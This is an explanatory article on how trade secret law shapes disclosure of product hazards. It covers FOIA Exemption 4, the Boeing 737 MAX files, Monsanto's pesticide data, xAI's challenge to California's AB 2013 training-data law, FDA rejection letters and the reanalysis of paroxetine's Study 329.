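# Trade secrets and the disclosure of AI hazards and incidents

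## What a trade secret is and how safety information becomes one

A trade secret is information that has economic value because competitors do not know it and that a business takes reasonable measures to keep secret. Recipes and customer lists are familiar examples. Companies that make hazardous products often hold the best evidence about the hazards, such as their own test results and the designs they abandoned. Some of that evidence meets the legal definition of a trade secret, and the company can then often keep it from the public, even after a government agency has read it.

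Disputes over treating safety information as a trade secret go back decades in the drug, chemical and aviation industries. They have now reached artificial intelligence, where US states are writing laws that require developers of the most capable models to publish safety documents but let them redact trade secrets. How much developers can redact depends on how broadly "trade secret" is defined.

### The definition

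Trade secret law is fairly uniform across borders. Article 39 of TRIPS, the WTO treaty on intellectual property, requires member states to protect information if it is secret, it has commercial value because it is secret, and the person who controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive, *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), repeats these conditions almost word for word. According to Dubey's *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union* (2026), the directive gave the EU its first common definition of a trade secret.

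In the United States, most states have enacted some version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model statute, and Congress added a federal right to sue in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. The federal definition, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2021), covers "all forms and types of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic, or engineering information". Such information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it derives "independent economic value, actual or potential," from others not knowing it. The Uniform Act has essentially the same test.

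**Secrecy** depends on who already knows the information or can easily get it. Under TRIPS and the Directive, information is secret if people who normally deal with that kind of information neither know it nor can readily get it. The US definition depended on what "the public" knew until 2016, when Congress replaced those words with a reference to another person who could profit from the information. A fact that every chemist in the trade knows is therefore not a secret, even if customers don't know it. But a company can hold a secret whose parts are all in textbooks, because TRIPS and the Directive also protect the way the parts fit together. For example, a safety test that combines six standard procedures in an order nobody else has thought of could qualify.

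US and EU trade secret law both allow reverse engineering and independent discovery, so an outside laboratory that buys a product, tests it and finds a hazard has not taken anyone's trade secret. However, the EU Directive leaves room for contracts that forbid reverse engineering.

**Reasonable measures** include restricted access and confidentiality agreements with staff and suppliers. A company that wants to preserve a possible claim has to limit who sees the information from the start, whether it is a recipe or a safety finding. Facts that an employee has memorised can be trade secrets even if the employee took no documents, under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Trade Secret—Defined*.

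**Economic value** has to come from the secrecy itself, and this is the requirement a bare hazard finding is least likely to meet. If a manufacturer learns that its heater catches fire, rivals can't build a better heater from that fact alone. Disclosure would hurt the manufacturer because customers would stop buying, not because it would lose a technical lead. A lawyer for the company might reply that rivals could profit by advertising the fires, and the US text does refer to value from "disclosure or use". The Directive's preamble is broader still. It treats information as commercially valuable if its release would probably undermine the holder's "business or financial interests", which would cover most bad news about a company. A preamble only guides the reading of the articles, but a company could cite this one to argue for keeping a hazard secret.

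### Test methods, failures and capabilities

Hazard findings usually appear in documents that also describe how the company tested, what it tried before and what its product can do. All of these details can qualify as trade secrets.

Test methods are the kind of safety information that most easily qualifies as a trade secret, since the US definition expressly lists methods, techniques, processes and procedures. In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, Hattingh (2025) imagines an AI developer with a novel and very efficient safety test that a competitor could reconstruct from its basic premise. The developer might redact the entire procedure and still comply fully with a disclosure law. Readers would then learn that a test took place but could not judge whether it was any good.

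A failed experiment can qualify as a trade secret because a rival who hears of it saves the cost of repeating it. Hattingh lists "knowledge of what does not work" among the things an AI company may protect, and the same reasoning applies to any research business. But a failure is often also a safety result. If a drug company drops a compound because it damaged the livers of test animals, the result that would save a rival money is also evidence of a hazard.

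According to Hattingh, even the existence of a capability can be a trade secret if the developer treats it as one and revealing it would erase the developer's lead. The same fact may also be safety information. If a test shows that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, the developer has learnt about both a danger and its own technical progress.

### Claims that nobody has examined

The holder of a trade secret treats the information as secret and doesn't have to register it with any office. An inventor who wants a patent, by contrast, has to file an application, which an examiner reviews and the patent office publishes. As Hattingh points out, a company often gets confirmation that its information is a trade secret only when the matter is argued in court, and until then it has a strong incentive to treat doubtful claims as valid.

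The people with the most reason to contest a trade secret claim are badly placed to do so because they haven't seen the information. Litigation does not make it public either. Under the Directive, participants in a trade secret case may not disclose even an "alleged trade secret" once the judge has identified it as confidential. That duty ends if a final decision finds that the information never met the definition, or if the information becomes generally known in the trade. The rule makes sense because no court can make published information secret again. But it also means that, during the case, an invalid claim protects information about as well as a valid one. Judges may penalise a claimant who brings a manifestly unfounded case in bad faith, but those penalties do not apply to claims that never reach a court.

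### Confidential business information and Exemption 4

When someone asks a government agency for a company's safety file, the dispute is often over confidential business information, which is commercial information that agencies withhold from the public, whether or not it is a trade secret. (The US drug regulator calls this confidential commercial information.) In the United States, the main rule is Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act, the 1966 law that lets anyone request federal records. Exemption 4 allows agencies to withhold trade secrets, and also commercial or financial information that they obtained from a person outside the federal government and that is "privileged or confidential".

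"Trade secret" has a narrower meaning under this exemption than in the statutes above. The Department of Justice guide to the exemption traces this meaning to a 1983 decision of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many cases against agencies. The court requires a direct link between the secret and the process of making the product, so in 2001 it held that an airbag's features and performance were not trade secrets. A requester may still be refused such information, because it can be exempt as confidential commercial information. The court reads "commercial" broadly, and has applied it to safety reports from a nonprofit nuclear industry institute because disclosure could affect the fortunes of the institute's member utilities.

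For decades the main constraint was how courts defined "confidential". In *National Parks* (1974) the D.C. Circuit held that information was confidential if disclosing it would make it harder for the government to obtain such information in future, or would substantially harm the submitter's competitive position. In *Critical Mass* (1992) the court confined that test to information that companies had to submit. Information they submitted voluntarily was confidential if they did not customarily release it.

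The Supreme Court ended this arrangement in June 2019, in a case about grocery stores. Argus Leader Media had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store took in food stamps every year. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 retailers but withheld the sums. After a two-day trial, a district court found the predictions of competitive harm speculative and ordered the department to release the sums. The department did not appeal, but a grocers' trade group, the Food Marketing Institute, intervened and took the case to the Supreme Court, which reversed by six votes to three, according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* explains that the justices read "confidential" in its ordinary sense of private or secret and found no requirement of competitive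 harm in the statute. Information now qualifies as confidential at least where its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

Since 1992, at least in the D.C. Circuit, information that companies submitted voluntarily had faced only an easy test for confidentiality. The 2019 decision therefore mattered most for information that companies must submit, which includes much of what a safety regulator collects. For that information, evidence that the company usually keeps it private has now largely replaced evidence that disclosure would cause harm.

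Two things soften this. The justices left open whether an assurance of privacy is always necessary, but the Department of Justice advises that information loses its confidential character if the agency told the company beforehand that it would publish it. What an agency announces when it asks for data can therefore largely determine whether the data counts as confidential. The Act also separately requires foreseeable harm, and courts disagree about what qualifies. The federal appeals court in New York looks for harm to the submitter's commercial or financial interests, which brings back part of the old test, while a district court in California has treated the loss of privacy as sufficient harm, as the Department of Justice guide recounts.

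The D.C. Circuit's *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc., and Paul Hudson v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2023) shows how this works for safety files. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the aircraft. Boeing modified it, and the agency cleared it to fly again in November 2020. A passengers' group asked for the documents behind that decision. The FAA found more than 100 and withheld or redacted most of them. Boeing argued that disclosure would show competitors its "certification methods, and testing processes", and a Boeing paralegal maintained that even tables of contents would give them a "roadmap". Boeing's chief executive had promised "the most open book the world has ever seen" on the subject, and the FAA had also spoken of transparency. The judges found these statements too general to count as notice that the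 agency would release these documents, and they upheld the withholding. The FAA did release material where its staff disagreed with Boeing's objections and the company gave way.

### Why the law protects secrets at all

There is a serious case for protecting trade secrets, because research costs money and a rival who can copy the result for nothing will undersell the company that paid for it. The Directive's preamble rests mainly on this argument and adds that small firms rely on trade secrets even more than large ones. It also argues that protection encourages sharing, because a company can show its know-how to a research partner if it has a legal remedy when the partner leaks it. A company that develops a better safety test may likewise want some return on it, but the case for protection is weaker for safety work because everyone else is safer if the test spreads.

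The other argument is that companies tell regulators more when they trust them to keep it confidential, and the *National Parks* test incorporates this reasoning. The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) suggests that the broader exemption might make some firms more willing to supply information. The argument is most persuasive for voluntary reports, because a company that must submit its test data can't refuse. But that company can still choose how much to explain, and a regulator who receives only the legal minimum may miss something important.

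### Regulators, competitors and the public

Much of the conflict eases once one asks who exactly is to be kept in the dark. A company with a real trade secret needs to keep it from competitors. It has no comparable commercial reason to keep it from a regulator who is bound to confidence, and the Directive leaves intact any national or EU rule that requires companies to disclose trade secrets to authorities, or indeed to the public. (In the United States, forced publication also raises a constitutional question, because the courts treat trade secrets as property.)

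Informing the public without helping competitors is harder, since competitors can read whatever the public reads. Even so, TRIPS treats disclosure and commercial use separately. Governments that require test data on new drugs or farm chemicals must protect the data against "unfair commercial use" by rivals. They must also protect the data against disclosure, unless publication is necessary to protect the public or they have taken steps to stop rivals from exploiting the data. It is often also possible to publish a hazard without the details competitors could use. "This heater catches fire above 40 degrees" gives customers the information they need and reveals little about how the company found out.

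### Other reasons for silence

Companies also withhold safety information for reasons unrelated to competitors, and reforming trade secret law would not remove those reasons.

Liability also gives companies a reason to withhold safety information. The next plaintiff can use an internal report that a product injures people as evidence, whether or not a rival could use it. Limits on how courts and regulators may use a report help, as does a safe harbour, a legal promise to spare companies specified penalties if they meet conditions such as prompt reporting.

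Security is a separate reason to withhold information, because attackers could exploit a flaw that nobody has fixed. It calls for delaying disclosure and limiting it to a few recipients. This reason usually weakens once the flaw is fixed, whereas trade secret protection can last as long as the information stays secret.

Reputation has the least support in law as a reason for secrecy. The Department of Justice guide cites a 2013 ruling that embarrassment over an investigation does not make the records "commercial". Where reputation is the only obstacle to disclosure, a plain duty to publish should be enough.

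Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer, regardless of market value. In a 2017 case in the guide, an email that expressly asked for legal advice was privileged, but a reply that merely copied in a lawyer was not. Because the privilege covers only the communication, a reporting rule can still require disclosure of the underlying facts.

A company need not reveal which of these reasons it has for withholding information, and the trade secret label is attractive because it covers so much. Hattingh expects some developers to redact material for other reasons when they can argue that it is a trade secret. Companies also sometimes say nothing because no rule requires them to disclose.

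Years before the fight over the recertification files, Boeing assured the FAA that new flight control software on the 737 MAX would activate only in one rare manoeuvre. According to the D.C. Circuit, which drew on Boeing's own agreement with prosecutors, an employee discovered that the software also triggered at ordinary flying speeds, and Boeing did not correct the record. Pilots' manuals never mentioned the software. Boeing had been telling buyers that pilots of the older model could learn to fly the aircraft in a few hours on a tablet. No change to Exemption 4 would have exposed the problem, because the FAA could not release information that Boeing had not given it.

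## When a government may force a company to publish its secrets

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The usual example is land taken for a road. If a trade secret counts as property, a law that makes a company publish one might also be a taking, and a regulator that releases a company's safety tests might have to pay for them. The Supreme Court has decided only one case on this question, and that case concerned safety tests.

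### Monsanto's pesticide data

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984) arose from the federal pesticide law, which requires a company to register a pesticide before selling it and to submit test data with the application. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental data it submitted, according to Justice Blackmun's opinion for the Court. Competitors would have found the data valuable, and Monsanto guarded them closely.

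Congress changed the rules for pesticide safety data twice. The original 1947 law barred officials from revealing formulas but did not mention safety data. In 1972 Congress let companies mark parts of a submission as trade secrets and barred the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from publishing anything the agency agreed was a trade secret. The EPA thought the ban covered little beyond formulas and manufacturing processes. Pesticide companies sued and won rulings that safety data could be trade secrets too, which stopped the agency from publishing much of the evidence behind its approvals.

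In 1978 Congress gave qualified requesters access to health, safety and environmental data on pesticides, even if the data were trade secrets. It kept manufacturing processes and some details of inert ingredients secret unless the EPA found that disclosure was necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk. It also barred the EPA from giving the data to representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the submitter's consent. Monsanto challenged the disclosure provisions and those that let the EPA use one company's data to assess a rival's application, and a district court blocked them all.

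The Supreme Court agreed with Monsanto that its trade secrets were property. Missouri, where the company had its headquarters, treated them as property, and the Constitution protects property rights that state law creates. To decide whether publication would take that property, the Court turned to *Penn Central*, its 1978 decision about building above Grand Central Terminal in New York. Under *Penn Central*, courts weigh three factors:

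- the economic impact of the government's action on the owner
- how far the action interferes with the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations
- the character of the action, which includes its public purpose and how closely it resembles an outright seizure

A reasonable investment-backed expectation is something the owner was entitled to count on, rather than merely hope for, when it invested. The Court found this factor so strong that it settled the case. Whether Monsanto had such an expectation depended on when it had handed over the data.

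| Date of submission | What the law said about safety data | Is publication a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing specific | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The EPA must keep trade secrets confidential | Yes, if the company had marked the data as trade secrets |
| From 1 October 1978 | The EPA may disclose the data | No |

From October 1978, Monsanto knew the terms and applied for registrations anyway. The Court held that a company that voluntarily submits data in exchange for the economic advantages of registration can hardly call later disclosure a taking, provided that it knew the conditions and they are rationally related to a legitimate government interest. Between 1972 and 1978, the government had explicitly promised secrecy, and it could not withdraw that promise for data it already held without paying compensation.

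The ruling on the oldest data is harder to explain. A general criminal statute, the Trade Secrets Act, already barred federal employees from releasing trade secrets without legal authority. The majority held that this statute did not promise the companies confidentiality, and that a firm in an industry under such public scrutiny should have foreseen disclosure. Justice O'Connor dissented. She could not see why a criminal prohibition created a weaker expectation of confidentiality than the 1972 provision, which prescribed no penalty unless the person disclosing meant to defraud. Her objection is a good one, but under the majority's ruling, a general ban on leaks protects a company less than a specific promise about its data.

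Monsanto could not stop publication even of the data it submitted in the years when the government had promised confidentiality. The Court lifted the injunction because the company could sue the federal government for compensation afterwards. It also left Congress to decide how much disclosure the public needs, and observed that disclosure lets outsiders check the EPA's decisions.

### Tobacco ingredients

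States have had more difficulty forcing companies to disclose their secrets. In 1996 Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of every brand in descending order of quantity. The state could publish a list if there was a reasonable scientific basis for thinking that publication "could reduce risks to public health" and its attorney general advised that publication would not be a taking. The companies sued before handing anything over.

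A divided First Circuit, the federal appeals court for Massachusetts and neighbouring states, struck the law down. Torruella's lead opinion in *Philip Morris Incorporated v. F Reilly* (2002) considered all three factors. On expectations, it reasoned that Massachusetts had long protected trade secrets and could not remove that protection simply by passing a new law. It distinguished *Monsanto* because Monsanto had already submitted its data voluntarily, whereas the tobacco companies were resisting a demand for theirs. It also found the economic impact potentially enormous, since rivals had tried and failed to reverse engineer one another's products, the lists would make this much easier, and some brands were worth billions of dollars.

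The character of the law decided the case. Publication would destroy the secrets entirely, yet Massachusetts had to show only that publication "could" help protect health. Torruella pointed to less destructive laws that the companies already obeyed. Minnesota required them to report publicly whether their products contained any of a few named substances, including arsenic and lead. Texas collected ingredient lists for each brand but kept trade secrets confidential. Nothing in the record showed that such rules, or a combination of them, would fail to protect health.

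Massachusetts also argued that it was only setting a condition for selling tobacco in the state. Torruella replied that Monsanto had received valuable government benefits, namely a registration and a period of exclusive use of its data, and that permission to sell a legal product was not such a benefit. Selya, the second judge in the majority, reached the same result with a shorter argument. He came close to a rule that publishing a secret is always a taking if its owner reasonably expected to keep it. The law firm Holland & Knight (2004) noted that the court issued an injunction instead of ordering payment, although the Constitution's text provides only for compensation.

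The decision is persuasive authority against forcing companies to publish their recipes, but it is much weaker authority against forcing them to publish hazards, because Torruella treated Minnesota's approach as an acceptable alternative. A state can tell smokers which cigarettes contain arsenic without revealing the recipe for any brand.

### California's training-data law

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of the data they used to build their systems. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, whether they include copyrighted or personal information, and whether the developer cleaned or modified them. The law applies to systems released since January 2022. It exempts some systems, such as those for national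 security, but has no exemption for trade secrets.

AB 2013 is a consumer transparency law and doesn't require developers to report dangerous capabilities. But training data can bear on safety. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, points out that outsiders could use the law's training data summaries to judge whether a model is vulnerable to data poisoning, in which someone plants material to make the model misbehave. They could also check whether a model had already seen the questions used to test it.

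OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in December 2025. It also posted a limited summary that it says reveals no trade secrets, but it feared that the state would demand more. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), xAI asked the court to block the law, AB 2013, while the case went on, and gave two theories of how the law takes its property.

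The bolder theory is that AB 2013 is a per se taking, meaning a court need not weigh any factors. In a 2021 case about union organisers' access to farms, the Supreme Court held that a government that appropriates an owner's right to exclude others has taken property, whatever its reasons. xAI argued that a trade secret consists entirely of the right to exclude, so forced publication must be a taking. Hattingh knows of no case in which a company has won on this theory, though Selya's vote in the tobacco case came close. The theory would work only if the summary itself contained the secret. If xAI has a secret method of filtering data, for example, it can say that it filters its data without describing the method. Hattingh argues that a disclosure that only gives clues to a secret is not enough for a per se taking.

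xAI's alternative theory relies on *Penn Central*.

On economic impact, xAI argued that rivals who learned the sources and sizes of its datasets could fill gaps in their own training or copy its models. This claim is plausible for a detailed list but less so for a summary as general as those its competitors have already published, and nobody outside xAI can check it.

On expectations, the company said that it began investing in early 2023, a year before legislators introduced the bill, and relied on state and federal trade secret law. Hattingh replies that states have long required disclosures from businesses, and that nobody developing AI in 2023 could reasonably have assumed that regulation would not follow. The claim looks strongest for models released before the governor signed the bill in September 2024, because xAI can't withdraw them retroactively. For data it has gathered since, the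 company knew what the law would require, which is close to Monsanto's position after 1978. (Torruella would say that such notice does not settle the matter.)

xAI objected to the character of the law, complaining that AB 2013 does not let anyone mark information as confidential and does not warn the public of any danger. It argued that consumers care how a model performs and that only competitors could use dataset details. Hattingh concedes that the public interest in disclosure is less obvious than for food ingredients, and that disclosure to a regulator might satisfy some of it. But researchers and journalists can interpret a summary for consumers, who could therefore benefit from it even though most would not read it.

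Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court for the Central District of California refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. He based the ruling on a question that comes before the three factors, which is whether xAI had shown that the law threatened a trade secret at all. According to *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026), he accepted that datasets and details about them could hypothetically be trade secrets but found xAI's pleading too "generalized, abstract" to succeed at this stage. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint about xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals".

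A company in xAI's position can't describe its secret in a public filing without losing it. Courts normally solve this problem by receiving the details under a protective order that limits who may read them. xAI's own motion cites such orders from other lawsuits over AI training data. It is therefore reasonable to expect a developer to tell at least the judge exactly what it stands to lose.

### Compelled speech

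xAI also argued that AB 2013 violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. This claim does not depend on secrecy. A company could bring it against a duty to publish facts that its rivals already know, and neither compensation nor an exemption for trade secrets would necessarily dispose of it.

The state's chance of defeating the claim depends on which test the court applies. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that its law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and most laws fail. *Central Hudson*, a test for commercial speech, requires that the law directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. *Zauderer* is the easiest test for the state to meet. It covers disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial, and requires only that they not be unjustified or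 unduly burdensome.

PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that Bernal treated AB 2013 as a duty to speak directly to the public rather than report to the government. Ninth Circuit precedent generally subjects such duties to strict scrutiny unless the speech is commercial. Bernal found that the speech was probably commercial because the summaries inform people who are deciding whether to use a model.

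The judge then chose *Central Hudson*, according to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). The disclosures might well have met the *Zauderer* conditions, but the Supreme Court has rarely used that test outside misleading advertising. Bernal wrote that xAI's suggestion that consumers could learn nothing useful from dataset information "strains credulity". But further evidence might show that the summaries are of little use or that the law demands too much. xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning on speech, but it needed to show that it was likely to win to get an injunction. A separate complaint that the law was too vague also failed for the time being.

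xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, calling the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reported. The court heard argument on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* Because the appeal concerns only the injunction, a win for California would not end the lawsuit.

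### Whether early exemptions make later laws harder to defend

Hattingh thinks the case matters beyond training data because it will help settle what AI developers can reasonably expect. A rule becomes harder to change once companies have planned around it. The same reasoning applies to the new frontier AI laws in California and New York, which let developers redact trade secrets from their safety documents. If a legislature later removed that exemption, developers could say they had relied on it when they invested, much as Monsanto relied on the 1972 promise.

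*Monsanto* offers some support for this worry, but also the best reply to it. The 1972 promise protected only the data that companies submitted while it was in force. Congress changed the terms in 1978, and Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted after that. A legislature that repealed an exemption for AI developers could likewise apply the change to future models and leave old documents protected. The public would lose little if those documents concern models that nobody uses any more, but it would lose more if developers carried the same test methods from one model to the next.

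Permission to redact is also different from a promise of confidentiality. Under the 1972 law, the government promised confidentiality for trade secrets that companies submitted. An exemption from a publication duty only allows developers to withhold certain information for now, which is closer to the situation before 1972, when the law made no such promise.

A developer would cite the tobacco case in response. The companies there had a reasonable expectation though the regulator had promised them nothing, and advance notice did not defeat that expectation. But if ordinary trade secret law is enough to create the expectation, an exemption adds little to it. On either reading, Hattingh's worry seems real but modest. Legislators who share it could state in the exemption that they may narrow it for future models.

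A pending drug-pricing case could matter more than any exemption. Oregon requires drug companies to report pricing information, which the state publishes, but it withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. A district court held that publishing trade secrets under this public-interest exception would be a taking. The Ninth Circuit reversed in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), with one judge partly dissenting. Inverse Condemnation, a blog on property law, notes that Oregon had not disclosed any trade secrets. xAI argues that AB 2013 is worse than laws like Oregon's because it requires publication without a case-by-case decision on whether the public needs the information.

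The drug companies' trade group, PhRMA (2026), has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether firms in "highly regulated" industries categorically lack reasonable expectations in their trade secrets. Morgan (2026) of the Washington Legal Foundation reported that the justices invited the federal government's views in June 2026. If heavy regulation does remove those expectations, AI developers have a stronger claim today than drug companies do, but their claim will weaken as AI regulation grows.

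### Ways round a taking

Legislators can avoid much of this litigation by drafting carefully.

Governments can make disclosure a condition of a benefit, as the pesticide law did with registration. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, suggests that a licence to operate an AI model could serve as such a benefit. AB 2013 grants no licence, so California can argue only that developers are free to stay out of its market, the argument that failed when Massachusetts made it. Some scholars think even a licence would not be enough, because the government may not require a company to give up a constitutional right in return for a permit.

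An agency can easily give notice before the data arrive, and it should do so with any such condition. If it says at the outset what it may publish, and promises no secrecy beyond that, companies are in the same position as Monsanto after 1978. Notice also weakens a later claim that the data are confidential under Exemption 4. But it works best when a company submits data voluntarily to obtain something, and Torruella's opinion suggests that it may fail when the state orders publication.

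Disclosure to the regulator alone usually leaves the secret intact, provided that officials must keep it confidential. Texas took this approach with tobacco. This approach also reduces the speech problem, because the company reports to an agency rather than addressing the public. But under *Monsanto*, using protected data to assess a competitor's application could be a taking even if the public never saw the data. The public also has to trust the regulator's judgement, which is a serious drawback if the purpose was to let outsiders check that judgement.

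Compensation is the most direct answer, because the Constitution allows takings that the government pays for. The pesticide law sent disputes over payment for competitors' use of data to arbitration, and Musser recommends a similar procedure for AI. This would make a court less likely to strike down a whole statute, as the First Circuit did with a Massachusetts law that provided no way to pay. But an arbitrator would have to value a training method whose worth depends on how far ahead of its rivals a developer is, and the price might be more than a state could afford.

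A government may sometimes owe a company no compensation for forcing it to publish its secrets. Musser notes that courts have sometimes excused uncompensated takings in emergencies and have given states more leeway when they protect public health. A duty to publish evidence of a serious and specific danger would fit those exceptions much better than a general duty to describe training data.

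## Drug safety files that regulators keep confidential

Since 1978, US law has let qualified outsiders read the safety tests behind a pesticide, but much of the comparable evidence for medicines has stayed with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a company may sell a drug in the United States. The FDA learns far more about drugs than the doctors who prescribe them, and it has long treated much of what it learns as confidential commercial information.

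### From application to prescription

A company that wants to sell a new drug submits an application with evidence that the drug is safe, that it works and that the company can make it reliably. In human trials, investigators use case report forms to record what happens to each patient. The company combines these records into a dataset, then describes the methods and results at length in a clinical study report for regulators. Journal articles about the trials are usually much shorter, and some trials never reach a journal.

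Doctors rely mostly on the articles and the drug's official label. When the FDA approves a drug, it often also posts redacted documents from its review.

The FDA has disclosed much less about drugs it has not yet approved. Its regulations stop it from revealing even that an application exists unless this is already public, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *FDA Commissioner Makary Promises Real Time Release of Complete Response Letters* (2025). Even then, the agency must remove trade secrets, other confidential information and anything that identifies a patient from what it releases. An FDA task force noted in 2010 that the agency treated as confidential a "substantial amount" of information that did not qualify as a trade secret.

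The FDA can turn down a drug application at two points. Within 60 days it may send a refuse-to-file letter, meaning the application is too incomplete to review. If it completes a full review but can't approve the drug, it sends a complete response letter, which lists the deficiencies and may recommend ways to fix them. Until 2025 the FDA generally kept both kinds of letter confidential unless it later approved the drug, though companies could publish their own letters at any time.

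This confidentiality can matter to doctors even though they can't prescribe a drug that never reached the market. Some applications concern a new use for a drug already on sale, and doctors may prescribe it for uses the FDA has not approved. Rival companies may also be testing similar compounds on volunteers, whose safety could depend on what the FDA learnt from somebody else's trial.

### What companies announce

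Lurie, Chahal and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs*, measured how much of the letters' content companies disclosed in press releases. As FDA staff, they could read the confidential letters. They took the 61 applications that had received a first complete response letter between August 2008 and June 2013, split each letter and any press release about it into separate statements, and checked which ones matched. The companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters. Press releases matched 93 of the 687 statements in the letters, or 14 per cent.

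Seven of the FDA's letters reported higher mortality among treated patients, but only one of the companies' press releases mentioned it. The FDA called for a new safety or efficacy trial in 32 letters, and in 13 of those cases the company did not say so in a press release.

These figures count every statement equally, so a company that left out ten small manufacturing points would score badly even if it had reported the main problem. The comparison with press releases would also miss anything more a company said in a securities filing. The FDA also had an interest in the result. *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* (Karst and Torrente, 2015), an article on a blog about FDA law, presented the study as part of an agency "campaign" to release the letters. Still, these limits do little to explain why companies left out the deaths in six cases out of seven.

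Another FDA team, which included some of the same researchers, later examined refuse-to-file letters. Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*, studied all 103 that the agency's drug centre had sent for selected types of application submitted from 2008 to 2017. Companies disclosed less than in the earlier study, even though the team searched securities filings as well as press releases and counted a partial mention of a reason as disclosure.

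| | Complete response letters (Lurie and colleagues) | Refuse-to-file letters (Chahal and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Letters with a company announcement | 50 of 61 | 16 of 103 |
| FDA statements or reasons that companies disclosed | 93 of 687 (14%) | 35 of 644 (5%) |
| Safety and efficacy statements or reasons disclosed | 52 of 341 (15%) | 11 of 196 (6%) |

No company published any of the 103 refuse-to-file letters in full. The FDA posted redacted versions of 29 after it approved the drugs, with a median delay of 34 months. As of July 2019, the public still did not know that 66 of the letters existed.

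The 27 refusals that probably matter most to prescribers concerned new uses or new patient groups for drugs already on the market. Companies announced two of these refusals and disclosed none of the FDA's 182 reasons.

Of the 16 letters that companies announced, 14 went to firms with shares trading in the United States. The only private American company to announce one did so in a securities filing, because it was preparing to list its shares. This pattern partly reflects where Chahal and colleagues looked, since private companies file little with the securities regulator, but private companies can issue press releases too. Companies seem to have disclosed these letters mainly because investors needed to know, and an announcement written for investors may leave out information a doctor would want.

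Trade secrecy explains only some of this silence. A company may have a commercial reason to keep the details of a failed trial from its rivals. But when it announces a rejection and leaves out that more of the treated patients died, it protects no obvious competitive secret. It more likely fears for its reputation or share price. The FDA's confidentiality rules made the omission safe, because outsiders could not compare the announcement with the agency's letter.

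### Paroxetine and Study 329

Companies can also mislead doctors about a drug already on sale, and outsiders may need the full trial records to find out. The best-known example is Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine (sold as Paxil) that SmithKline Beecham, now GSK, ran in the 1990s. The company randomly assigned 275 adolescents with major depression to eight weeks of paroxetine, the older antidepressant imipramine, or a placebo. A 2001 journal article reported that paroxetine was safe and effective for such patients. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* recounts that New York's attorney general sued GSK for consumer fraud in 2004, alleging that the company had suppressed and misreported trial data.

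In 2013 a group of researchers asked drug companies to publish their abandoned trials and correct misleading articles. GSK gave no sign that it would correct the article on Study 329, which it said "accurately reflects the honestly-held views of the clinical investigator authors". So Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) reanalysed the trial in *Restoring Study 329*. The clinical study report was already on GSK's website, but they had to use a remote system, open only to people GSK had approved, to see the data on individual patients. After negotiation, GSK added about 77,000 pages of case report forms.

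The analysis followed the company's original protocol, which set out in advance what the trial would measure. Depression scores, on a scale from 0 to 52, fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine (95% confidence interval 9.1 to 12.3) and by 9.1 points on placebo (7.5 to 10.7). The difference was 1.6 points, and the protocol had treated 4 points as large enough to matter to patients. The differences among the three groups were not statistically significant.

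The 2001 article based its favourable conclusion on four outcome measures that were not in the protocol, and only these gave significant results. According to the company's study report, the measures were in an analysis plan drawn up about two months before anyone learnt which patients had taken which drug. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for evidence of that plan and did not get it.

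The reanalysis also found clinically significant increases in harm in the paroxetine group, including suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The researchers reviewed case report forms for 34 per cent of the participants and concluded that the company had filed some events under mild labels such as "mood lability" when the forms described suicidality.

Le Noury and colleagues disclosed that one of them had been an expert witness for plaintiffs in cases about paroxetine, and that a law firm had paid another to analyse GSK documents in a class action over this trial. These interests deserve some weight because reclassifying harms takes judgement. A sceptic could reasonably want somebody else to repeat the reclassification, which is possible because the team posted its data. The finding that paroxetine did not work is harder to dispute because the analysis followed the company's own plan.

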